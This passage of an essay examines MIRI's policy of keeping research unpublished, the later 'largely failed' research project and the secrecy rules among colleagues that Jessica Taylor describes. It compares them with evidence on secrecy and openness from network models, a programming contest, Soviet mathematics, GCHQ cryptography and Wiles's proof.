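| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short in three of the five areas. An outsider could not tell whether the research had gone worse than Garrabrant had hoped or more of it was secret. MIRI said that the secret share had turned out larger than he expected and that the scores did not measure its overall progress. It called the published results interesting but not groundbreaking. Because it could not predict what it would disclose in 2019, MIRI also stopped making these forecasts, and the public lost one of its few ways to check MIRI's expectations.

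MIRI discussed some unpublished work openly. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen had found a way to make logical induction Bayesian, using a prior that trusts the beliefs of a logical inductor. Nobody had written up the idea, but MIRI described it and said that it was arguably cheating.

Nondisclosure continued, and MIRI (2020) reported that most of its research outside the new directions was also nondisclosed by default and that the published part was "unrepresentative" of the whole. It singled out two public theories from that year, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism. Nondisclosure hardly affected some people MIRI paid. One wrote in a LessWrong discussion that they published the vast majority of their work because they did not pursue ideas they thought would do more harm than good.

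### "Largely failed"

MIRI grew quickly during these years. Its budget for 2017 was $2.1 million. In 2018 it spent just over $3.75 million, about $1 million more than planned, on things like interns, eight workshops for computer scientists and a new office. MIRI had promised to offset the harm that nondisclosure would do to recruitment, and recruitment went fairly well. More than 170 people applied for 30 places on its summer programme in 2018, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before, though the 2018 applicants applied before the announcement. MIRI (2019) told donors that its research team had doubled in two years.

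The reports on the secret work became less confident each year. MIRI described its 2018 progress as "steady and significant", although slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 it still saw steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, it published a statement by Soares that the search for new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

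Soares offered three possible explanations for the failure without choosing between them: MIRI might have carried out the project badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. He also said the work had been moving too slowly for the time he thought was left. Some of his colleagues still believed in the theory and tried to rescue the project, while others moved to new experiments or left MIRI. The failure did not make him more optimistic about other groups' work.

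Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because MIRI had not released the technical details. A student who wanted to try something similar could not find out which approaches MIRI had already tried or where they had failed. MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure promptly and bluntly, which few organisations do, but other researchers could learn little from the announcement.

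The project's failure is weak evidence against secrecy. Soares did not list secrecy as a cause, and finding a replacement for gradient descent would probably have been extremely hard under any circumstances. The project also consisted mostly of building software, so we can learn little from its failure about how secrecy affected the theory in "Embedded Agency".

MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about three and a half times its 2017 budget. It had expected to spend $6.8 million, and it attributed most of the difference to the pandemic, when it moved many of its staff to the countryside. The $7.4 million covers the whole institute, and MIRI did not say how much of it went to the failed project, only that the new directions had been its largest focus for several years.

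### The tiling result

In the 2018 announcement, Soares also claimed to have "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the tiling agents problem, the question of how an agent that relies on proofs can approve a successor that does the same. He had been working mostly on the new directions at the time. In a footnote, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he was not putting much time into writing papers.

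In its review of 2018, MIRI still called the paper "forthcoming". It warned readers not to confuse Soares's result with one it had published by Eisenstat, which solves a version of the problem for agents that are uncertain about logic. MIRI did not include the paper in its list of public work for 2020, and no version seems to have appeared since.

MIRI had itself presented the problem to the public. It had asked LessWrong readers to look for mistakes in the 2013 draft, and Weaver had answered with a formal system of his own. Neither Weaver nor those readers could find out whether Soares had removed the obstacle or had changed the question, as several earlier proposals did. Soares may also have found a mistake later, or decided that the result was less interesting than he had thought. A claim that nobody can check is of little use to researchers, so the Löbian obstacle remains open in the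 public literature.

Fear of helping AI companies is unlikely to be the reason in this case, since Soares had already decided to publish. MIRI had stopped giving priority to writing things up, which can keep even a harmless theorem private.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to both reflective oracles and logical induction. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor 2021) describes rules in force well before the public announcement. By her account, in early 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect advanced AI much sooner, and the institute then became very secretive. Many of her colleagues worked on projects she learned almost nothing about. She and others were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone with a secret project to reveal that it existed. They were supposed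 to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

Taylor also disagreed with MIRI's leaders about how soon advanced AI would come. She recalled that people discouraged her from writing a blog post on the question, on the grounds that discussing it honestly in public would bring AI closer. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. She pointed out that people cannot easily question a restriction they are not allowed to discuss.

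Her description contrasts with what had happened at MIRI the year before. In February 2016, Garrabrant told the whole office about his idea for logical induction, and he and Taylor had a proof the same day. Under the later rules, if his project had been secret, Taylor would not have known she could help unless an executive had seen the connection first.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully describing her experiences as she remembered them, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations. For example, she had written that he often spoke of a plan to have an AI design the technology for copying a human mind into a computer. He said that this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he had never had much confidence in it, and that when he said "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He did not mention the rule against asking colleagues about their work in this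 reply.

Much of the argument under Taylor's post was about what had caused her severe mental health crisis in October 2017. The cause has no bearing on whether her description of the secrecy rules is accurate. She thought the atmosphere around MIRI had contributed to the crisis. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander mainly blamed a circle of people outside the institute, while admitting that he did not have hard evidence for all his points. Taylor answered him in December 2021 in *Occupational Infohazards*. By then her original post had dropped from more than 200 points to 61 and his comment stood at 382, which she took to mean that readers thought he had discredited her.

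Kosoy, whose research MIRI supported, found this part of the account the most worrying. She could accept that only some employees should know certain secrets, but it seemed "very extreme" to her to make people go through an executive because even a project's existence was too dangerous to mention. She had doubts about MIRI's policy before she learned of this.

Another commenter thought that internal secrecy defeated its own purpose. He argued that if MIRI's researchers understood the dangers better than the rest of the world, they should be as productive as possible, which required being able to talk to one another without asking permission. Someone replied that armies and intelligence agencies divide up information this way because anyone can make a mistake and someone who knows less can reveal less, not because they distrust their staff. The commenter accepted that he had not given much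 thought to how organisations work.

Others in the thread noticed limits to the comparison with intelligence agencies. These agencies protect facts they already have, such as the name of a source, whereas MIRI was trying to discover something. One participant thought a project close to building a powerful AI would certainly need to guard against spies, but doubted that MIRI could get there before much larger companies, particularly if its researchers did not talk to one another. Another wrote that openness among colleagues was probably still better on balance, though less clearly than he had first thought.

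### What donors could not judge

The reviewer who wrote for donors tried to compare each organisation's yearly output with its spending. In December 2018 he found that, apart from a few pieces such as "Embedded Agency", MIRI had published essentially nothing, and he called this "very awkward" to deal with. He did not want to pressure anyone to reveal something dangerous to get funding. But an organisation might also be silent because it had failed to produce anything, because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from important secret work. Funding everyone who claims to have such work invites fraud, but refusing gives honest researchers a reason to reveal too much.

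He thought donors could trust secret research if the people doing it were morally impeccable and followed a code that the donors understood, but he did not think this was true of MIRI or many other organisations. He also suggested that a few large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to the rest. If MIRI had such an arrangement, he did not know of it. Employees might also expose any wrongdoing without giving away the research. He added that by hiding its best work, MIRI could make the whole field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

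He raised the problem again a year later, observing that many talented people in history had spent years in isolation on something pointless. This time a LessWrong reader defended MIRI, arguing that hardly anyone had checked its work when it was open, either. The reader said that MIRI had once written many formal papers in case a field formed around them, but almost nobody read them or built on them. He added that its most attentive critics, such as Christiano and Dai, had mostly said they did not see how the research would lead to safe AI, which did not prove that it would fail. He still thought secrecy was bad for public discussion, and he hoped MIRI would release a few clear results in the meantime, like the tiling result.

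Someone answered that one outside check had mattered a great deal. Open Philanthropy thought poorly of MIRI's papers in 2016 and then gave it much more money, partly because of an expert's opinion of logical induction. This is the better argument, since the expert could form that opinion only because MIRI had shown the theory to outsiders. Nothing from the new directions could be tested the same way, because none of it was available.

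A LessWrong commenter suggested another basis for trust, that Yudkowsky's earlier public writing had demonstrated his insight. That is a reasonable way to decide whom to fund at first, but it becomes less informative with each year that the newest work stays hidden. In late 2021, one of MIRI's defenders argued that it was not a campaigning group because it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years".

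Small donors gave less. MIRI's annual fundraiser brought in $951,000 in 2018. For 2019, MIRI reported $601,120, including matched gifts, when it had hoped for $1 million. Secrecy may have contributed, but donations had already fallen in 2018 along with the price of cryptocurrency. MIRI did not depend on this money, because Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI had received by its 2020 update. MIRI did not say in that update whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had read the unpublished research.

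### Without an institute

MIRI's Agent Foundations team ended in June 2024. Its members kept working independently and in public, and produced at least two theories that anyone could read and criticise, factored space models and condensation. Much of their work at MIRI is unknown, so it is impossible to say whether they produced more afterwards.

In 2026 Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant reunited at Resolution, a new nonprofit with a large office in Berkeley. Their team has two other members, Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni, and its stated purpose is to continue in the spirit of the old one. Gillen, who announced the team, thought that its research, like most work on AI safety, was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrived soon, and that delaying or stopping the race to build it was generally more important. He still saw some value in adding to what people know, and he wanted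 curiosity to be a motive too, because without it researchers easily drift away from the deepest confusions.

### Resolution's approach to publishing

Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent, is a much larger venture than MIRI was. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders came mainly from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics. Resolution plans to pursue several theories of AI safety at once, each under a director with considerable independence, and to use AI systems to do much of the work.

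Resolution's founders wrote that their default would be to "publish openly and at a fast pace, subject to dual-use review". Dual-use research can serve harmful as well as useful purposes, so the review addresses the same fear that MIRI had in 2018. But Resolution's default is to publish a result unless someone finds a reason to hold it back, whereas at MIRI someone had to make a case for releasing a result, and any that nobody got round to discussing stayed inside. The founders did not explain who would carry out the review, what would count as too dangerous, or how long it might take, and the practical difference between the two policies depends largely on these details.

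MIRI and Resolution both argued that time was short. Soares took this as a reason to stop explaining things to outsiders. Resolution's founders reasoned that if separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, there will be time for just a handful of exchanges. They therefore wanted to put researchers from different schools in one building, and they expected open publication to make it easier to work with other organisations. They also wanted to stay independent of the large AI companies, partly so that they could "yell" if they found that the problem was harder than people hoped. MIRI had also announced its failure, but Resolution's founders said in advance that their plan included finding and publishing obstacles.

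Some things will probably stay private. The founders expected AI companies to share their most advanced models only with organisations that have good security. They hoped to let other nonprofits use their tools for automated research, but did not know whether the security requirements would allow this.

Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It will receive $108 million in any case, and the other $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. A small part of the grant is for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to the decision. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had reviewed MIRI's work at length before giving it $500,000. The two grants are hard to compare because the new one pays for a whole organisation and a great deal of computing, and Resolution did not say how much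 would go to agent foundations.

The grant announcement contains no further information about what Resolution will publish. When Gillen explained his team's decision to join, he said he had worried that an organisation devoted to automating safety research might also make AI systems more powerful in general. His best guess was that Resolution would use existing systems and avoid research that could improve them, but he wrote that joining was not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else that happened there. He expected disagreements, and said that Resolution planned to publish some of its future discussions about them.

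## What other theoretical fields show about working in secret

MIRI's researchers believed that keeping their ideas private would let them think more freely and lose less time, but their only evidence was their own impressions. Better evidence comes from computer models of scientific communities, a randomised experiment, and the records of scientists whom politics cut off from one another.

### A model in which hearing less helps

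The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, argued that a group of scientists can be more reliable when its members hear less from one another. In his model, adapted from one by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, medical researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with some probability that the new treatment is better, uses whichever treatment looks better, and then updates that probability on the results of his own trials and those of the colleagues he is in contact with. Only trials of the new treatment provide new information, so if it is better but everyone gives it up, nobody will find out.

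In Zollman's example the new treatment is better, and four researchers give this a probability of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two, C and D, try it. Both are unlucky and get a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 2/3 (0.4/0.6), so someone who hears of both multiplies them by 4/9.

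| Researcher | At the start | If everyone shares results | If nobody shares results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If they share their results, all four prefer the old treatment and lose the better one for good. Otherwise, D carries on, and her next trial may correct the mistake. The chance that both trials mislead is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so this kind of bad luck is fairly common.

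Zollman simulated larger groups 10,000 times for each arrangement. Groups arranged in a ring, where each person hears only from two neighbours, settled on the better treatment more often than groups where everyone hears from everyone, but took much longer. He also tried every possible network of three to six people. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. In such a network, a run of bad results for the better treatment spreads slowly, so someone elsewhere can keep trying it.

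The ring only loosely resembles an institute that keeps its results private, because everyone in the ring shares results with someone. Zollman suggests limiting information only "without making the network disconnected". Under nondisclosure, MIRI's staff could read whatever outsiders published, but outsiders heard little from MIRI. Taylor described rules under which colleagues did not ask about one another's projects. Those rules look more like a sparse network, except that some projects may have had no links at all.

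### How narrow the effect is

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with different parameters. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected network drops below two percentage points if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. The advantage also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment and the fully connected network found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected network took 20. The advantage grows when each researcher runs fewer trials per round, because small samples mislead more often.

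So less contact between researchers helps only when the group is small, evidence is scarce and the rival theories are nearly equal. Otherwise it slows everyone down. In some related models, more contact is better, for example when researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse, or when someone is trying to mislead the rest. In a preprint of the same paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase missing from the published abstract.

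Agent foundations arguably meets all three conditions. It has a few dozen people, hardly any experiments, and several approaches that nobody can easily rank. So Zollman's argument holds up better here than it would in a large field. But Rosenstock and colleagues think such groups have better remedies. Some members can be stubborn or curious enough to keep working on an unpopular theory, and everyone can demand more evidence before giving one up. Either remedy preserves a variety of approaches without hiding results.

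Stubbornness and isolation also combine badly. Zollman later found, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), that limited information and extreme initial beliefs can each keep a group from settling too early, but that a group with both never settles on the truth. Many people in agent foundations had firm convictions. Wu and O'Connor likewise warn, in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022), that whatever keeps a field diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

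The analogy also calls for caution because the model's researchers are misled by bad luck in their trials, which only more trials can correct. A mathematician's mistake may instead be a faulty step in a proof, which a single reader can correct. The model is more relevant to choosing which approach to pursue, where a few discouraging results could make a small group abandon a good idea.

### A programming contest

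An experiment with real people found a similar loss of variety. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a fast and accurate program for annotating genetic sequences. Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the 733 people who signed up into three groups of similar skill. The participants did not know the contest had different versions.

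In the open group, everyone could read the code of every submission as soon as it came in. In the closed group, participants saw only one another's scores until the contest was over. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second. Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. The closed group's money went to the five best programs. In the open group, half went to the five best programs and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

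| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People in the closed group reported working longer, an average of 14.1 hours against 10.0 in the open group, and together they tried more approaches, but many of those approaches were poor. The open group's members constantly read one another's code and converged on a few good methods, and their best programs were much better.

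Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that openness generally gives better results. They ran each version only once, because they wanted large groups, and this problem may have suited a group that converged early. The closed group tried more varied approaches, and might have done better on a problem where the obvious approach fails. Boudreau and Lakhani are more confident that early disclosure helps people build on one another's work but reduces effort and narrows the search.

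The result gives some support to MIRI's belief that people explore more widely in private. The mixed group's results suggest working alone first and sharing afterwards, since that group tried nearly as many approaches as the closed group and had the highest median. MIRI's December 2013 workshop, with its prompt public reports, was close to this pattern. But the contest lacked the main danger of private theoretical work. TopCoder scored every program automatically, which can't be done for a decision theory, so even someone working alone soon knew how good a submission was.

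### Soviet mathematicians

Soviet mathematics is the largest example of a theoretical field that worked in isolation. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran describe how the state restricted travel, opened letters from abroad and required special permission to publish in other countries. In 1936 a political campaign attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals. Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost entirely in Russian and within the Soviet Union.

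Soviet and American mathematicians came to concentrate on different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. They were extremely good at some of their specialities. The probabilist Andrey Kolmogorov attracted gifted students to Moscow for four decades, and one of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem from David Hilbert's list while very young.

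Isolation thus preserved variety, as Zollman's model would suggest, but people on the other side could not use the results. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Around 1990 he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

Much of this work had not been secret. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, though the best results often appeared in books that nobody translated. After 1990, American citations of *old* Soviet papers also rose by about 40% relative to the earlier trend. Americans evidently needed to meet people who could tell them what was worth reading. Putting a result online may therefore achieve little without personal contact, which is consistent with Eisenstat's workshop report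 having ten views.

The economic effects of ending the isolation were less favorable. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, where they competed for jobs, journal space and attention. Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose fields overlapped with Soviet ones to those whose fields did not. Complete overlap reduced a mathematician's output by about 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, when the average American mathematician published 6.8. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no sign that total output grew much.

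The study measures how a fixed number of jobs and journal pages were divided among more people, so it doesn't show that exchange does little for mathematics. It counts papers, and treats one that solves a problem after 20 years the same as any other. It also cannot show how Soviet mathematics would have developed with open borders.

For a small field, the more important fact is the size of the Soviet mathematical community. The study includes more than 12,000 Soviet mathematicians, who were cut off from the West but not from one another and had their own journals, seminars and rivals. A Soviet specialist in differential equations could find expert critics without leaving Moscow, while an agent foundations researcher who talks only to colleagues may have four or five critics.

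### The break in exchange after 1914

The First World War cut scientists off from work they had been using, and the Allied countries went on boycotting scientists from Germany and its allies after it ended. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that scientists cited less recent foreign research after 1914, and that the titles of papers from different countries became less alike. Because the war disrupted everyone's work, the paper compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home.

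Afterwards, scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in the best journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The economist Carlo Schwarz and his coauthors found that the decline was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%. A few outstanding results therefore seem to matter far more to other scientists' work than the rest do.

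MIRI thought nondisclosure would slow down few outsiders. Those few were in the same position as the scientists who had relied on foreign research, and they had no second source. MIRI could still read everyone else's work, so the wartime evidence is a better guide to how much nondisclosure held back the student who was planning a dissertation on MIRI's questions than to how much it held back MIRI.

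### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography in secret a few years before others discovered them openly. Until then, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages, and delivering keys safely was very expensive for armed forces. In 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, realised that sharing a key beforehand might be unnecessary if the receiver took part in the encoding. In January 1970 he showed that such a scheme was possible in principle, but his version used tables far too large to construct. His colleagues looked for a flaw in the idea and found none, but for more than three years they could not find a practical method.

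Clifford Cocks solved the problem in late 1973. He had studied number theory and had been at GCHQ for only a couple of months when a colleague mentioned Ellis's idea to him. By his own account, the solution took him about half an hour. In his scheme, the receiver picks two prime numbers, for example 3 and 11, and announces only their product, 33. Someone who wants to send the number 4 calculates 4³³, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver calculates 31¹⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Finding the exponent 17 requires knowing the two primes, and when the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer.

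Cocks's friend Malcolm Williamson tried to find a flaw in the scheme and instead discovered a second method, which lets two people agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ did little with these discoveries. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that it was secure.

That same year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published Williamson's method, which they had found independently, in "New Directions in Cryptography". In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a more general version of Cocks's. Rivest and Shamir had proposed schemes and Adleman had broken them, until they found one he couldn't break. GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

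Diffie and Hellman also saw that public-key encryption could be used to sign messages, which GCHQ's researchers seem to have missed. The owner of the secret exponent signs a message by applying that exponent first. In the example, she calculates 4¹⁷, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16. Anyone can then calculate 16³³, divide by 33 and get back 4, which confirms that the message came from her. GCHQ had been thinking about how to deliver military keys, which didn't require strangers to check signatures.

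The open researchers also attacked one another's systems. In 1978 Hellman and Ralph Merkle published a scheme based on a different mathematical problem, and Shamir broke it four years later. In 1977 the MIT group offered $100 to anyone who could decode a message protected by a 129-digit number, and in 1994 hundreds of volunteers around the world used their computers to decode it. Users learned from such attempts which systems to avoid and how long their keys had to be.

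Secrecy did little harm to the checking of the original ideas, because GCHQ had plenty of good mathematicians. It did more harm to the choice of problems and the extension of results, because people outside had different needs, asked different questions, and soon far outnumbered those inside.

Ellis later defended GCHQ's silence in a history of the discovery. He wrote that most scientists publish because their work gains value by spreading, whereas a code maker wants opponents to know as little as possible. MIRI's fear of helping AI companies is a similar reason for secrecy. GCHQ's secrecy, however, delayed other people by only a few years.

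Like GCHQ, a field of a few dozen people is a small circle with a shared idea of what the work is for. But it lacks GCHQ's supply of mathematicians and the many outside researchers who made GCHQ's silence almost harmless. If MIRI doesn't publish Soares's solution to the tiling problem, very few people could rediscover it. Cocks found the answer because someone at work told him the question, so the story is also a warning about secrecy between colleagues.

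### Wiles and Fermat's last theorem

The best example in favour of working alone is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from part of a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are defined by a certain kind of cubic equation. Wiles, a professor at Princeton, spent about seven years trying to prove that part. He told almost nobody because he thought public interest would ruin his concentration. To avoid questions, he published older work in small instalments.

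In early 1993 Wiles told his colleague Nicholas Katz the secret. Wiles presented the most difficult part of the proof as a graduate course so that Katz could check it. The students did not know what the material was for and soon stopped coming. Katz found nothing wrong. That June, Wiles announced his proof at a conference in Cambridge and submitted a manuscript of about 200 pages to a journal, which divided it among six referees.

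Katz was one of them. He spent the summer checking his chapter line by line and emailed Wiles whenever he did not understand something. In August he asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, and his method did not give one in every case he needed. Katz had missed the gap when he heard this part of the proof as a sympathetic listener in the lectures, and he found it only when his job was to be satisfied with every line.

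Wiles kept the manuscript from the public while he tried to repair it alone, and admitted the problem that December. In January 1994 he brought in Richard Taylor, a former student who knew the subject well. In September Wiles realised that an approach he had given up years earlier would work with help from the method that had failed. The proof appeared in 1995 in two papers, one of them written with Taylor. By 1999 Taylor and three other mathematicians had extended it to the whole conjecture about elliptic curves.

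Secrecy hurt the checking of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It did not hurt his choice of problem, because mathematicians had wanted a proof for some 350 years and Ribet had shown publicly what remained to be proved. Other mathematicians had to wait for publication to extend the work, but then did so quickly.

MIRI's argument about focus fits Wiles well. He produced his proof in private, and constant questions might have prevented it. But he used tools that other mathematicians had published, he always meant to publish, and there were enough specialists to fill a panel of referees. He also started from an exact statement that everyone agreed was worth proving. Agent foundations has few such statements. Its researchers spend much of their time deciding what "trust", "fair" or "the same algorithm" should mean, and someone who chooses a poor definition may spend years proving correct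 theorems about it. The field is also much worse off for referees. The papers that Open Philanthropy sent out for review in 2016 had one or two outside readers each.

### What a proof checker can replace

Proof assistants such as Lean and HOL can now do part of what Katz did. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. A secretive institute could use one to find a gap like Wiles's without showing the proof to anyone. A proof assistant would also have rejected the faulty probability bound that a reviewer found in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*.

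In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked for help formally verifying a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He considered it perhaps his most important, but the argument was so intricate that he was not quite sure of it, and he suspected that few others had checked the details. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin verified the hardest part in Lean within about six months and finished the rest in July 2022. They simplified the argument along the way, and Scholze said that he understood better why it worked. But the project was entirely public, and the volunteers found the simplification themselves, using Lean only to confirm that it was correct.

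A proof assistant can verify that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that it is the theorem its author wanted. A reader of the 2013 draft on probabilistic logic noticed that the main theorem, as written, was probably trivial, because it left out the sentences about probability that were the point of the paper. A correct proof of that version would have passed any computer check. Similarly, the 2016 paper on reflective oracles left part of Kalai and Lehrer's problem unsolved, and someone had to compare the paper with the original problem to see this.

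A formal statement of Soares's tiling result, with a proof that a computer could verify, would have let outsiders confirm the theorem without a full paper. They would still have had to judge whether it answered the original question.

Other parts of the subject have nothing for a proof assistant to check yet. It cannot determine whether functional decision theory is right about the bomb, or what an agent should suppose when it imagines its own function returning something else. Readers also make many of their contributions before there is a proof, such as Taylor's suggestion to Garrabrant about continuous bets.
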